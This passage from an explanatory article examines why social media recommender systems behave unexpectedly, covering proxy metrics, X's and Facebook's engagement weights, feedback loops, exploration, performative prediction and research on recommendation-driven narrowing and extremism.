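Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025) describes a similar change. New parameters took three to six hours to reach Meta's live models in 2021 and 2022, and now take about a minute. Meta also found that, for many of its models, it matters more that parameters are recent than that they all come from the same version. Some updates include only the most important 10% of parameters, and a model can run for half an hour with some parts newer than others.

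Faster updates leave less time for checks, so Meta gives the teams that own its models three options:

- They can test an update for tens of minutes, send it to 10% of the servers, and wait another 15 minutes before sending it to the rest.
- They can test it for a few minutes and release it either all at once or after a one-minute trial on some of the servers.
- They can run only basic checks, send it out immediately, and undo it quickly if something goes wrong.

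The last option makes sense only if bad updates are rare and do less harm than the benefit of fresher parameters. Meta doesn't give failure rates to support this. Whether it's true probably depends on the model, because a minute of poor holiday recommendations matters less than a minute of showing violent videos to children.

### Meta's prediction-robustness programme

In July 2024, Meta described a wider effort to keep its advertising models' forecasts reliable and listed several difficulties. Because models involve randomness, engineers struggle to define a fault, let alone reproduce one. A small drop in quality looks much like an ordinary change in users' behaviour, but many small drops can add up to a large loss. The cause of a bad forecast may also lie several systems upstream of the model that made it.

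The programme's main safeguard, Snapshot Validator, tests each new version of a model on held-out data before it handles any user requests. By 2024 it covered more than 90% of Meta's advertising ranking models, and Meta credited it with cutting the number of corrupted versions by 74% in two years. Other software monitors the features and training data and automatically blocks abnormal values. This is sensible, but suddenly withholding a feature is risky because of entanglement.

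When something goes wrong, Meta's engineers use a set of debugging tools called Hawkeye. They also trace activity inside a network to work out why a model has become corrupted. Meta says such methods have halved the time engineers need to find the cause of a prediction problem.

These are Meta's own figures, and without the number of corrupted versions it's hard to know how serious the problem was or is. A test on held-out data should be good at catching a model that has diverged, but both runs in the bread and bicycle example would probably pass because they are equally accurate.

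### Are larger models more stable?

Platforms are moving to much larger networks, and whether this makes them more stable depends on the kind of stability.

Larger models seem more likely to fail during training unless engineers take precautions. Tang and colleagues found this at YouTube, and Meta has had similar trouble more recently. In March 2026, Meta described an advertising model with about a trillion parameters that it had launched on Instagram in late 2025. It said that numeric instability typically arises when engineers scale up deep models, and that it had removed some unstable terms from the network's design to deal with this. The model led to 3% more of the purchases and other actions that advertisers wanted, so the instability was evidently manageable. But Meta didn't report how often training had failed, or whether the new design failed less often than the old one.

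Generative recommenders can also fail in ways that ordinary ranking models can't. For example, training led OneRec to generate codes that matched no video.

It is less clear whether copies of a larger model agree with each other more. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger image network trained on far more data. Its copies disagreed on only 6% of ordinary photos, compared with 16% for the smaller network, perhaps partly because they made fewer mistakes. But when the researchers greatly reduced the photos' contrast, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracy rose from 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. If recommendation models behave the same way, a larger one might give more consistent results under normal conditions but still be unpredictable after a redesign or a major news event.

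Engineers could check this by training the model twice and measuring the prediction difference on both ordinary and unusual requests, but the second training run becomes harder to justify as models get bigger.

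## How the choice of goals and weights produces surprises

A ranking model can predict every user action perfectly and still produce a bad feed, because those actions are only a proxy for what the platform wants. This happens in the earlier example of the user who can't look away from fights.

In a proxy failure, the system does what its engineers programmed it to do, and that causes the problem, whereas the fault in Facebook's downranking stopped the system from doing what they had programmed. The code passes its tests and the target metric goes up, so monitoring doesn't flag a problem. Engineers find out, if they ever do, from something they weren't optimising, such as a survey.

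A proxy can be good on average but fail for the posts that people see. Suppose a platform wants friendly conversation and uses replies to measure it. Of 1,000 candidate posts, 980 lead to friendly exchanges and each have a 2% chance of getting a reply. The other 20 start arguments and each have an 8% chance. If the platform showed every post equally often, about 92% of replies would be friendly. But the system shows the 20 posts with the highest forecast chance of a reply, and all of them start arguments. This can happen even if nobody exploits the formula, and creators who notice what ranks well can make it worse.

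### The weights X published

X's August 2026 release shows what such instructions look like. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied out the weights, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
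| Liking | 0.5 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 |
| Clicking on the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score, so the table is not a list of X's priorities. Muting someone has almost twice the negative weight of blocking them, for example, but that doesn't mean X considers it almost twice as bad.

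As before, each weight multiplies a forecast about one viewer, not a count of past actions. Suppose a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance, or one in 10,000, of reporting it. Using only those two actions, the score is:

$$0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.0001 \times (-234) = 0.025 - 0.0234 = 0.0016$$

The tiny chance of a report almost cancels the like. This makes the order very sensitive to the report forecast. Here is the same post, A, beside another post, B:

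| | P(like) | P(report) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post B | 4% | 0.005% | 0.0083 |
| Post A, accurate forecast | 5% | 0.010% | 0.0016 |
| Post A, report forecast too low | 5% | 0.006% | 0.0110 |
| Post A, report forecast too high | 5% | 0.011% | −0.0007 |

With accurate forecasts, B ranks first. If the model underestimates A's chance of a report by four in 100,000, A ranks first instead. The forecast for likes would have to be wrong by almost two percentage points to change the score as much.

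An overestimate of one in 100,000 is enough to make A's total negative. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X compresses negative totals into a narrow band of scores just above zero and gives every post with a nonnegative total a higher score, so A would rank below all of them.

Errors this small are hard to avoid. A million views at A's true rates produce about 100 reports, and chance typically moves that count by 10%. The same views produce about 50,000 likes, which chance moves by only 0.4%. In the score, the error in the report term is about 20 times as large as the error in the like term. Retraining adds more variation. If two copies of X's model differed by 12% in their report forecasts, as copies of Google's small advertising model did in their click forecasts, A's score would move by 0.0028, which is more than the score itself.

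A real feed is probably less fragile than this, because about sixty predictions go into the sum and the others will often outweigh a small error in one. The effect of reports also depends on how likely they usually are. If the probability of a report were one in a million, the report term would subtract only 0.0002. An outsider who knows the weights but not the typical probabilities can't tell which actions decide the order.

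### Balanced weights

*Engagement Weight Calculator* quotes Twitter's 2023 documentation on how it chose its weights. Twitter's engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute about the same amount to the score on average. They later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

A rare action must have a larger weight than a common one to contribute as much to a post's average score. If people like 5% of posts and the weight on a like is 0.5, likes contribute 0.025 on average. If people reply to 0.2% of posts, replies must have a weight of 0.025/0.002 = 12.5 to contribute the same amount. Twitter published a weight of 13.5 for replies, according to a table by PostEverywhere, a vendor of social media software. The weight was 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

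Actions that contribute equally to the score on average can still influence the ranking unequally, because a term that adds the same amount to every post can't change the order. Suppose that among one user's candidate posts, the predicted chance of a like ranges from 4% to 6%, so likes add between 0.020 and 0.030 to the score. The predicted chance of a reply ranges from 0.05% to 0.8%, so replies add between 0.006 and 0.100. Replies will largely decide what this user sees, even though an engineer set the weights to make the average contributions equal.

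The balance also depends on how people use the app. If a redesign opens the reply box automatically and replies double, their average contribution to the ranking score doubles once the model has learned the new rate. Replies then count for more in the feed, although nobody has changed the weights.

Between 2023 and August 2026, X's weight on a like stayed at 0.5, its weight on a reply fell from 13.5 to 5, and its weight on a report went from −369 to −234. A different model now makes the forecasts, and the list of actions has changed too, so the same weight can have a different effect. The lower weight on replies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that X values them less.

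### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook's product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show each user relevant posts, and now they were to get friends and relatives to interact more. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and warned that people would probably spend less time on Facebook.

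*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), based on internal documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reports a second motive for the redesign of the feed. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Facebook feared that they would eventually leave, and redesigned the feed partly to reverse this trend. Its teams studied the decline but "never really figured out why metrics declined", as a data scientist wrote in 2020. They settled on professional content, especially video, as a likely part of the cause.

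To pursue the new goal, Facebook needed a number for how meaningful an interaction was. It used these points:

| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It called the total MSI, arranged the feed to maximize it, and used it to measure the change's success. Facebook built the first version in just over a month. CNN Business quotes a question from an internal note of December 2017 about how to choose the weights scientifically in so little time.

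A long comment earned 30 points whether it was kind or furious. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the effects. He pointed to the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments were from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for writing the post. If each share and comment earned 30 points, the post collected 870,000 points before multipliers, the same as 870,000 likes. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care, meanwhile, had trouble reaching readers.

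Peretti had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up his complaint and warned of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news.

The change did some of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer thought their feeds had got worse. Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from favouring comments and reshares, including the spread of misinformation, outweighed the benefits.

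The researchers later focused on the formula's "downstream MSI" component, which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In an invented example, a viewer has a 20% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of resharing it, and a reshare leads to three significant comments on average. The like is worth 0.2 points and the downstream comments are worth 0.02 × 3 × 30 = 1.8. Most of the post's score comes from other people's predicted reactions, which have little to do with whether this viewer wants to see it.

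Early tests showed that reducing this part of the formula for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing this but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had chosen MSI two years earlier to stand in for users' well-being, and it would now reject a fix for MSI's side effects if the fix materially lowered MSI. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

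### The weight on anger

Facebook added five emoji reactions in 2016: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 each counted as much as five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook took a reaction as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression. This was reasonable, but the formula rewarded a post whether someone clicked "angry" because they cared about a news story or because they couldn't stand the person who posted it.

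One Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, according to an article excerpted in Machine Learning Times. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

By January 2020 Facebook had decided to give all emoji reactions the same, lower weight. It later cut "angry" to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* reports that it did this because users disliked the angry reactions, not because of their effects on society. Lowering the weight also limited the spread of low-quality posts, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents.

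The same summary describes two other settings with large effects. Facebook multiplied the scores of some live videos by up to 600, until it capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook also set no upper limit on a post's score, so penalties did little to the most popular posts. For example, a 90% penalty would have worked well in tests on typical posts, but a post with a score of 10,000 would keep 1,000 points and still rank above an unpenalised post with 800.

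### Facebook's defence

Facebook disputed much of the criticism. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that the company had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch. Andy Stone, another spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage.

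Stone's point is correct, but Facebook's researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula favoured harmful posts. It's also quite possible that Facebook did research and testing and still chose the particular weights in a hurry. Testing before launch would have shown whether comments went up, but it was much less likely to show what publishers would write six months later. The leaked memos don't settle how much of the anger on Facebook came from the formula, since politics was getting angrier elsewhere too. But the tests on civic and health posts are good evidence that at least one part of the formula helped false content spread.

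James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

X now has a similar rule on a smaller scale. When two users follow each other, X raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when ranking one user's original posts for the other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the rule as a bet on conversation. It adds 0.30 to the score of a post with a 2% chance of a reply, and 0.03 to that of a post with a 0.2% chance. A friend's post about politics is probably more likely to get a reply than one about dinner, so it would gain more from the rule.

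### Searching for weights that work

An engineer can calculate how a new weight changes one post's score, but not how people will react once different posts reach the top. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe how Facebook tuned its News Feed with an automatic search for weights, much like the one Instagram's Explore later used. They treated the feed as an unknown function. They put in a set of weights, ran an A/B test and measured the results.

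Engineers cannot test every combination of settings. Thirteen settings with only three possible values each give about 1.6 million combinations, and a single online test can need data from millions of people. Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of tests by using the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

It starts from the assumption that similar settings give similar results. For a single weight, a common measure of the similarity between two values, *x* and *x′*, is:

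$$\text{similarity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x-x'}{\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

The method uses the data to estimate *ℓ*, which controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Suppose *ℓ* is 4, and a test with the reply weight at 10 raised comments by 2%. The similarity between 10 and 14 is 0.61. If this is the only test, and if its result is precise and we start by assuming no change, then the best guess for a weight of 14 is 0.61 × 2% = 1.2%. At a weight of 22 the similarity is only 0.01, so the test provides almost no information about the effect there. The full method, a Gaussian process, combines all the tests in this way and also calculates how uncertain each guess is.

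The uncertainty helps determine what to test next. The method picks the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best so far, counting any loss as zero because the team can keep the old settings. A change certain to gain 0.5% has an expected improvement of 0.5%. One equally likely to gain or lose 3% has an expected improvement of 1.5%, so the method chooses it, although the users in that test are exposed to the possible loss.

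To protect users and save time, Letham and Bakshy added a simulator. It replays past visits with different weights and adds up what the existing models predict people would do. Its results correlated with those of real tests but tended to exaggerate the effects, with larger errors for results further from those of the current settings. This is probably because people have limited time and attention, so somebody who stops to comment on one post may not get to the next. The size of the error also depended on which weights the engineers were changing, so they couldn't reuse a single correction.

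They instead fitted one statistical model to both the online and the simulated results, which let it learn the simulator's errors. They checked this on 99 outcomes from 11 tuning experiments, each with 20 online tests and 100 simulated ones. For most outcomes, a model that used only the online tests did little better than guessing the average. Adding the simulated tests made most of its predictions useful.

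In one search, the engineers tuned 13 settings to raise one metric without letting three others fall too far:

1. They tested 20 more or less random combinations on users and 100 in the simulator. Most of the 20 were expected to break at least one limit, and none of the rest beat the existing settings, which engineers had tuned by hand.
2. The method proposed 30 promising combinations, ran them through the simulator and selected about ten to test on users.
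3. It repeated the second step using the new results, and found significantly better settings after 40 online tests in all.

Tuning 13 settings with only 40 tests is impressive, but the results hold for the models and users of the time. A new ranking model would change the predictions that the weights multiply.

Automatic tuning can make a proxy failure worse, because it is better than a person at finding ways to raise the chosen metric. Letham and Bakshy mention that a News Feed team might want to maximise a measure of meaningful interactions. If arguments raise that measure, a more efficient search will find settings that produce more of them. Limits on other metrics help only with harms that somebody has thought to measure. In the 13-setting search, the last round improved the target partly by moving closer to the limits, so a team that sets a limit as a safety margin should expect the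 search to use up most of that margin.

### Using signals other than engagement

Platforms can ask people what they think of their feeds. Facebook's surveys in 2018 showed a decline in quality that the number of daily users did not, so survey answers contain information that engagement data lacks. The problem still looked much the same on X in August 2026. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) covers research in which X's feed wrongly treated outrage as interest.

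Survey answers are scarce, however. Suppose a platform shows a billion posts a day, surveys users on one in every 10,000 and gets a reply a tenth of the time. It collects 10,000 answers a day, compared with 50 million likes if users like 5% of the posts. Asking more often annoys people, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. X's code has a place for an occasional survey at the twelfth position in the feed, but Foreground Digital's list of weights doesn't include one for the answers.

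Because so few posts have survey answers, a platform has to train a model to predict what people would have said about the rest. That prediction then gets its own weight in the ranking score. It may be a better proxy than a click, but it is still a proxy, and engineers can't derive the right weight for it, just as they can't for a reply. If the weight is too low, the survey has no effect on the ranking, and if it's too high, the feed fills with posts that people approve of but don't read.

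A platform can also reduce the weight on engagement only for the subjects where it does the most harm, as Facebook did with civic and health posts. This limits what the platform loses, but somebody has to choose the subjects, and a classifier has to detect posts about them. Facebook's decision on political posts in 2021 followed the same reasoning. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits.

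The main drawback is lost engagement, which isn't always a loss to the business. In 2018 Facebook accepted a fall in time spent and mostly gained daily users. By 2020 it was unwilling to give up much MSI to reduce false and divisive posts. The documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe don't include an estimate of how much it would have lost, so it's hard to judge whether Facebook was avoiding a large or small loss of MSI.

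## How users and creators change the system that ranks for them

A platform can choose its weights carefully and still get surprises, because a ranking model learns from records that its own earlier versions helped to create. The feedback loop works like this:

1. The system picks a few posts out of millions to show a user.
2. The user can react only to those posts.
3. The platform logs the reactions and trains the next model on them.
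4. The next model has the most data about the posts, authors and subjects that the last one favoured, so it tends to favour them too.

A click may show what the user likes or only what the system put in front of them, and it is hard to tell which from the log. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this problem algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

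### Two equally good posts

Suppose posts A and B both have a true click rate of 10%, and the platform shows each to 20 people. By luck, A gets three clicks and B gets one. A result like B's is common, since a post with a 10% click rate gets at most one click in its first 20 views about 39% of the time. After those first 20 views each, the ranker always shows the post with the higher observed rate.

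| Post | Observed rate after 20 views each | Observed rate after 10,000 more views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3/20 = 15% | about 1,003/10,020 = 10% |
| B | 1/20 = 5% | 1/20 = 5% |

The ranker corrects its mistake about A because it keeps collecting data on A, but its mistake about B remains because B gets no more views. It would switch to B only if A's observed rate fell below 5%, which has only about a 3% chance of ever happening. The loop therefore tends to correct overestimates and leave underestimates uncorrected. B could even be the better post. If its true rate were 12%, it would still have a 29% chance of getting no more than one click in its first 20 views.

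Calibration wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 10% of the people who see A click on it, just as the ranker forecasts.

Real ranking models also use evidence from similar posts, so a few unlucky views do less harm to any one post. But a model can underrate a whole subject in the same way, and then show too few posts about it to collect the data that would correct the error.

### What exploration costs

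The remedy is exploration, or showing some items to learn how they perform, even when others have higher scores. If B gets 5% of the next 10,000 views, those 500 views produce about 50 clicks. B's observed rate rises to 51/520, or 9.8%, and the ranker has enough data to rate the two posts about equally.

Whether exploring B loses or gains clicks depends on B's true click rate. If it is 10%, the platform loses nothing. If it is 5%, the 500 views produce 25 clicks instead of 50, and the platform loses 2.5% of its clicks. If it is 12%, the ranker can make B its main choice and gain about 190 clicks over the following 10,000 views. The platform finds out which case it is in only after showing B to users. It also has to test a great many other posts. Giving 20 trial views to each of a million new posts takes 20 million views, and many of those views go to posts that people don't want.

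Some methods explore more efficiently by concentrating on items with little data. One of them, the upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tested, an item's score is:

$$\text{observed rate} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\left(1+t(\ln t)^2\right)}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the system has shown the item and *t* is the number of steps so far. If A has a 10% rate after 1,000 views and B has a 5% rate after 20, A scores 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and B scores 0.05 + 1.04 = 1.09. B gets the next view, and its bonus shrinks as it gets more views.

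Exploring all the time would make the feed much worse. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Some users got randomly chosen posts instead of ranked ones, and overall usage fell by 35%.

Too little exploration may discourage creators, because new ones can't find an audience. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models creators who decide how much to produce. In that model, more exploration lowers users' short-term satisfaction but increases creators' long-term engagement.

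### When interests reinforce themselves

In the example of A and B, people's tastes never changed. Jiang and colleagues examine what happens when seeing something changes how much a person likes it. They represent a user's interest in an item by a number, *μ*. In their simulations, the chance of a click is:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

Suppose that *μ* rises by 0.01 each time the user clicks the item and falls by 0.01 each time the user ignores it. At *μ* = 0, the user clicks half the time, so *μ* does not change on average. At *μ* = 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so *μ* rises by about 0.005 per view on average, which makes the next click more likely. At *μ* = −1, it falls by the same amount on average. A small initial preference can therefore grow into a very strong like or dislike.

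The researchers call interest degenerate if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting value:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert = \infty$$

They prove that this happens to an item the system keeps showing if interest can always rise when it is above a certain level and can always fall when it is below that level. To prove that interest moves away and never returns, they also assume that each step has a maximum size and that extreme interest tends to become more extreme by at least a fixed amount per step.

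In the simulations, a system with an exact model of the user's interests drove those interests to extremes faster than systems that had to learn them by exploring, so a more accurate model can make the problem worse. Random recommendations also drove interests to extremes, but slowly. Exploration usually slowed the process, but it could also speed it up by finding the items that reinforced interest most.

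The theory covers one user and treats items as independent of each other. The stronger result also fails if people get bored, because a very high interest would then tend to fall. Jiang and colleagues suggest limiting how often the system shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. That could work for individual videos, but it wouldn't help much with whole subjects such as cooking, because the new videos can be about the same subject.

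### When tastes stay the same

Chaney and colleagues assume instead that tastes are fixed, and still find that the loop narrows what people choose. They simulated 100 users and added ten new items at each step. Each user chose one item per step and never chose the same one twice. Users had a fairly accurate idea of what they would like, but were also more likely to choose items near the top of the list.

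The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were with the Jaccard score, which X uses to compare two accounts' connections. If two people each choose ten items and have four in common, they have chosen 16 distinct items and the score is 4/16 = 0.25. With six in common, it is 6/14 = 0.43. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

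When a recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly too alike, then returned to the ideal level of overlap. When it was retrained at every step, the excess overlap kept growing, but users did not get correspondingly more out of their choices. This happened with all four ordinary types of recommender tested. The users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap, perhaps because the models represented unusual tastes poorly.

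*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a similar result from newer simulations. Each user consumed a narrower range of items over time with every recommender tested, however much influence the recommender had.

### Does retraining settle down?

Engineers usually retrain a model to keep up with a changing world. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model's predictions performative when they change the world.

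For instance, a higher forecast moves a post up the page, where more people click on it. Suppose the click rate is 0.06 + 0.4 × the forecast. If the first forecast is 0.06, the click rate will be 0.084, and a model retrained on that data will forecast 0.084. This raises the click rate to 0.094, then 0.097, and eventually 0.10. At that point the forecast matches the result and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, and define it as:

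$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\ \ell(z;\theta)$$

Here *θ* is the model's parameters, *ℓ* is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and 𝒟(*θ*<sub>PS</sub>) is the data that appears when the platform uses the stable model. The stable model is the best one for the data that results from using it.

Repeated retraining is certain to reach a single stable point under these conditions:

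- Changing the parameters by some amount changes the data by at most *ε* times that amount.
- The penalty curves upward everywhere, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least *γ*.
- The slope of the penalty changes gradually, at a rate of at most *β*, as either the parameters or the data change.
- *ε* is less than *γ*/*β*.

In the example, with squared error as the penalty, *γ*/*β* is 1 and *ε* is 0.4, so each retraining removes 60% of the remaining gap. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose creators copy any joke the model rates highly until nobody clicks on it, and abandon any joke it rates poorly until it seems fresh again. A high forecast then produces a low click rate, the next model makes a low forecast, and the click rate rises again, so the forecasts could swing between high and low forever.

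A stable outcome isn't necessarily a good one. In the click example, the stable forecast of 0.10 has an average squared error of 0.09. A forecast of zero would push the post down the page until only 6% of people clicked, and its error would be 0.06, because rare clicks are easier to predict. Choosing the model with the lowest error, including its effect on the data, would therefore move the post down the page. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from the ones with the lowest error. Users wouldn't necessarily choose either kind of model.

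The theory also assumes that a model always produces the same data, no matter when the platform uses it. That is doubtful for a feed, because users remember what they saw last month and creators may take months to respond. The theory's bowl-shaped penalty is also a problem, since neural networks generally don't have one in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory to them by describing how the data depends on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. Engineers can also make retraining steadier by penalising large changes between models or by using results from several earlier rounds, two of the methods in the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026).

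### Creators respond too

Creators notice what ranks well and change what they make. Suppose 10% of new posts are provocative, and a new formula raises their share of what users see from 10% to 15%. The company measures this in a two-week test and decides that it is acceptable. Over the next six months, creators learn what works, and provocative posts grow to 20% of everything they produce. If the formula still favours such posts as strongly as it did at launch, they now fill 28% of the feed. The test was accurate, but it measured the formula's effect on posts that creators had made for the old one. (The extra posts also reach users who still have the old formula, so a longer A/B test could still understate the change.)

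Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions" may be an example. Liu and Dean (2022), in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, suggest that long comments may have had little to do with hostile content while Facebook was developing the measure. The link could have strengthened after launch, as people reacted to the new feed. They also quote an email from BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complaining of "pressure to make bad content or underperform". This is one publisher's account and doesn't show how much content changed.

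### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a 2022 campaign meant to get people to bed on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

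Luo and colleagues analysed a sample of 200,000 people, half with the bonus and half without it. About 18% of those with the bonus received a reminder, compared with 2% of those without it. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

The researchers think the system had underrated some users' interest in celebrity videos, much as the ranker underrated post B. It showed those users so few of the videos that it had little data to correct its estimate. The campaign forced it to show them more. People watched, and the system learned from their reactions and recommended more celebrity entertainment.

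The rise in use is convincing because the groups were randomised, but the evidence for this explanation is less direct. It comes from patterns such as which subjects gained exposure and which users responded most. Some people might have looked for more celebrity videos themselves, without the ranker recommending them. The effect is also surprisingly large for at most one boosted video per person.

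If the explanation is right, this is a good example of **emergent behaviour**, a pattern that nobody designed any component to produce and that appears only when people use the system. The videos contained advice to sleep, the bonus moved them up, and the model learned from what people watched. Each part worked as its designers intended, and testing the parts separately would not have revealed the rise in late-night use. The term doesn't imply that the system has a purpose. Some surprises have other causes, such as the bug behind Facebook's downranking failure.

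### Simulations and observations

A large experiment at Netflix points in the opposite direction from the simulations, which suggest that recommenders make people's choices narrower and more alike. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, compared two groups among 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the test.

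They measured concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each title's share. If two titles each get half of all plays, the index is 0.5, and if four each get a quarter, it is 0.25. In the group with the improvements, the index fell 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. People watched 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

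Aridor and colleagues argue that better algorithms can identify a good match from less data, and so rely less on titles that are already popular. In the earlier example, such an algorithm would need fewer views to detect that B is as good as A. But the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, probably because there was still too little data on those titles.

All the researchers worked for Netflix, but the bigger limitation is that the experiment compared a newer system with an older one, and both had learned from data shaped by Netflix's recommendations. The experiment shows that improving a recommender can make viewing less concentrated, which is evidence against the idea that personalisation always concentrates it. It didn't measure the feedback loop's effects over several years, and results from a catalogue of professional films and programmes may not apply to a feed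 where anyone can post.

Other observations fit the simulations better. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that the films the site recommended and the films people engaged with both became less varied over time. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used bots with set interests to watch videos. TikTok strongly increased the share of videos that matched those interests, usually within the first 200 videos, and the variety gradually declined. The bots probably exaggerate how much people's feeds narrow, because they follow a fixed rule and don't lose interest in a topic as people do.

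### Do recommendations lead people to extreme content?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) recounts later findings that seemed to conflict. Some audits found that recommendations could lead towards extremist videos, but studies of real viewers found that they mostly reached such videos through subscriptions and links from other websites.

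Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask how an algorithm could favour extreme content without being the main reason people watch it. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The two extreme topics each made up 12.5% of the videos and appealed strongly to only a few users. For each user, the recommender found the ten others with the most similar histories and suggested what they had watched.

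The researchers first made users pick recommendations at random. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When the researchers then let users choose according to their own preferences, most ignored extreme videos, and the system learned to recommend fewer of them. On average, users watched less extreme content than they would have chosen from the full catalogue without a recommender.

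Both sets of findings about YouTube could therefore be correct. Bots that click on everything show where recommendations could lead, but not where most people go. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call their model something like an "existence proof" because it shows only that this explanation is possible. They tested one group of settings, and the model leaves out changing tastes and creators' incentives. The model isn't specific to politics, and they say the same could happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

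Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested the question on YouTube itself. They took the viewing histories of 125 real users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each user, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real user had watched. The others followed recommendations by a fixed rule:

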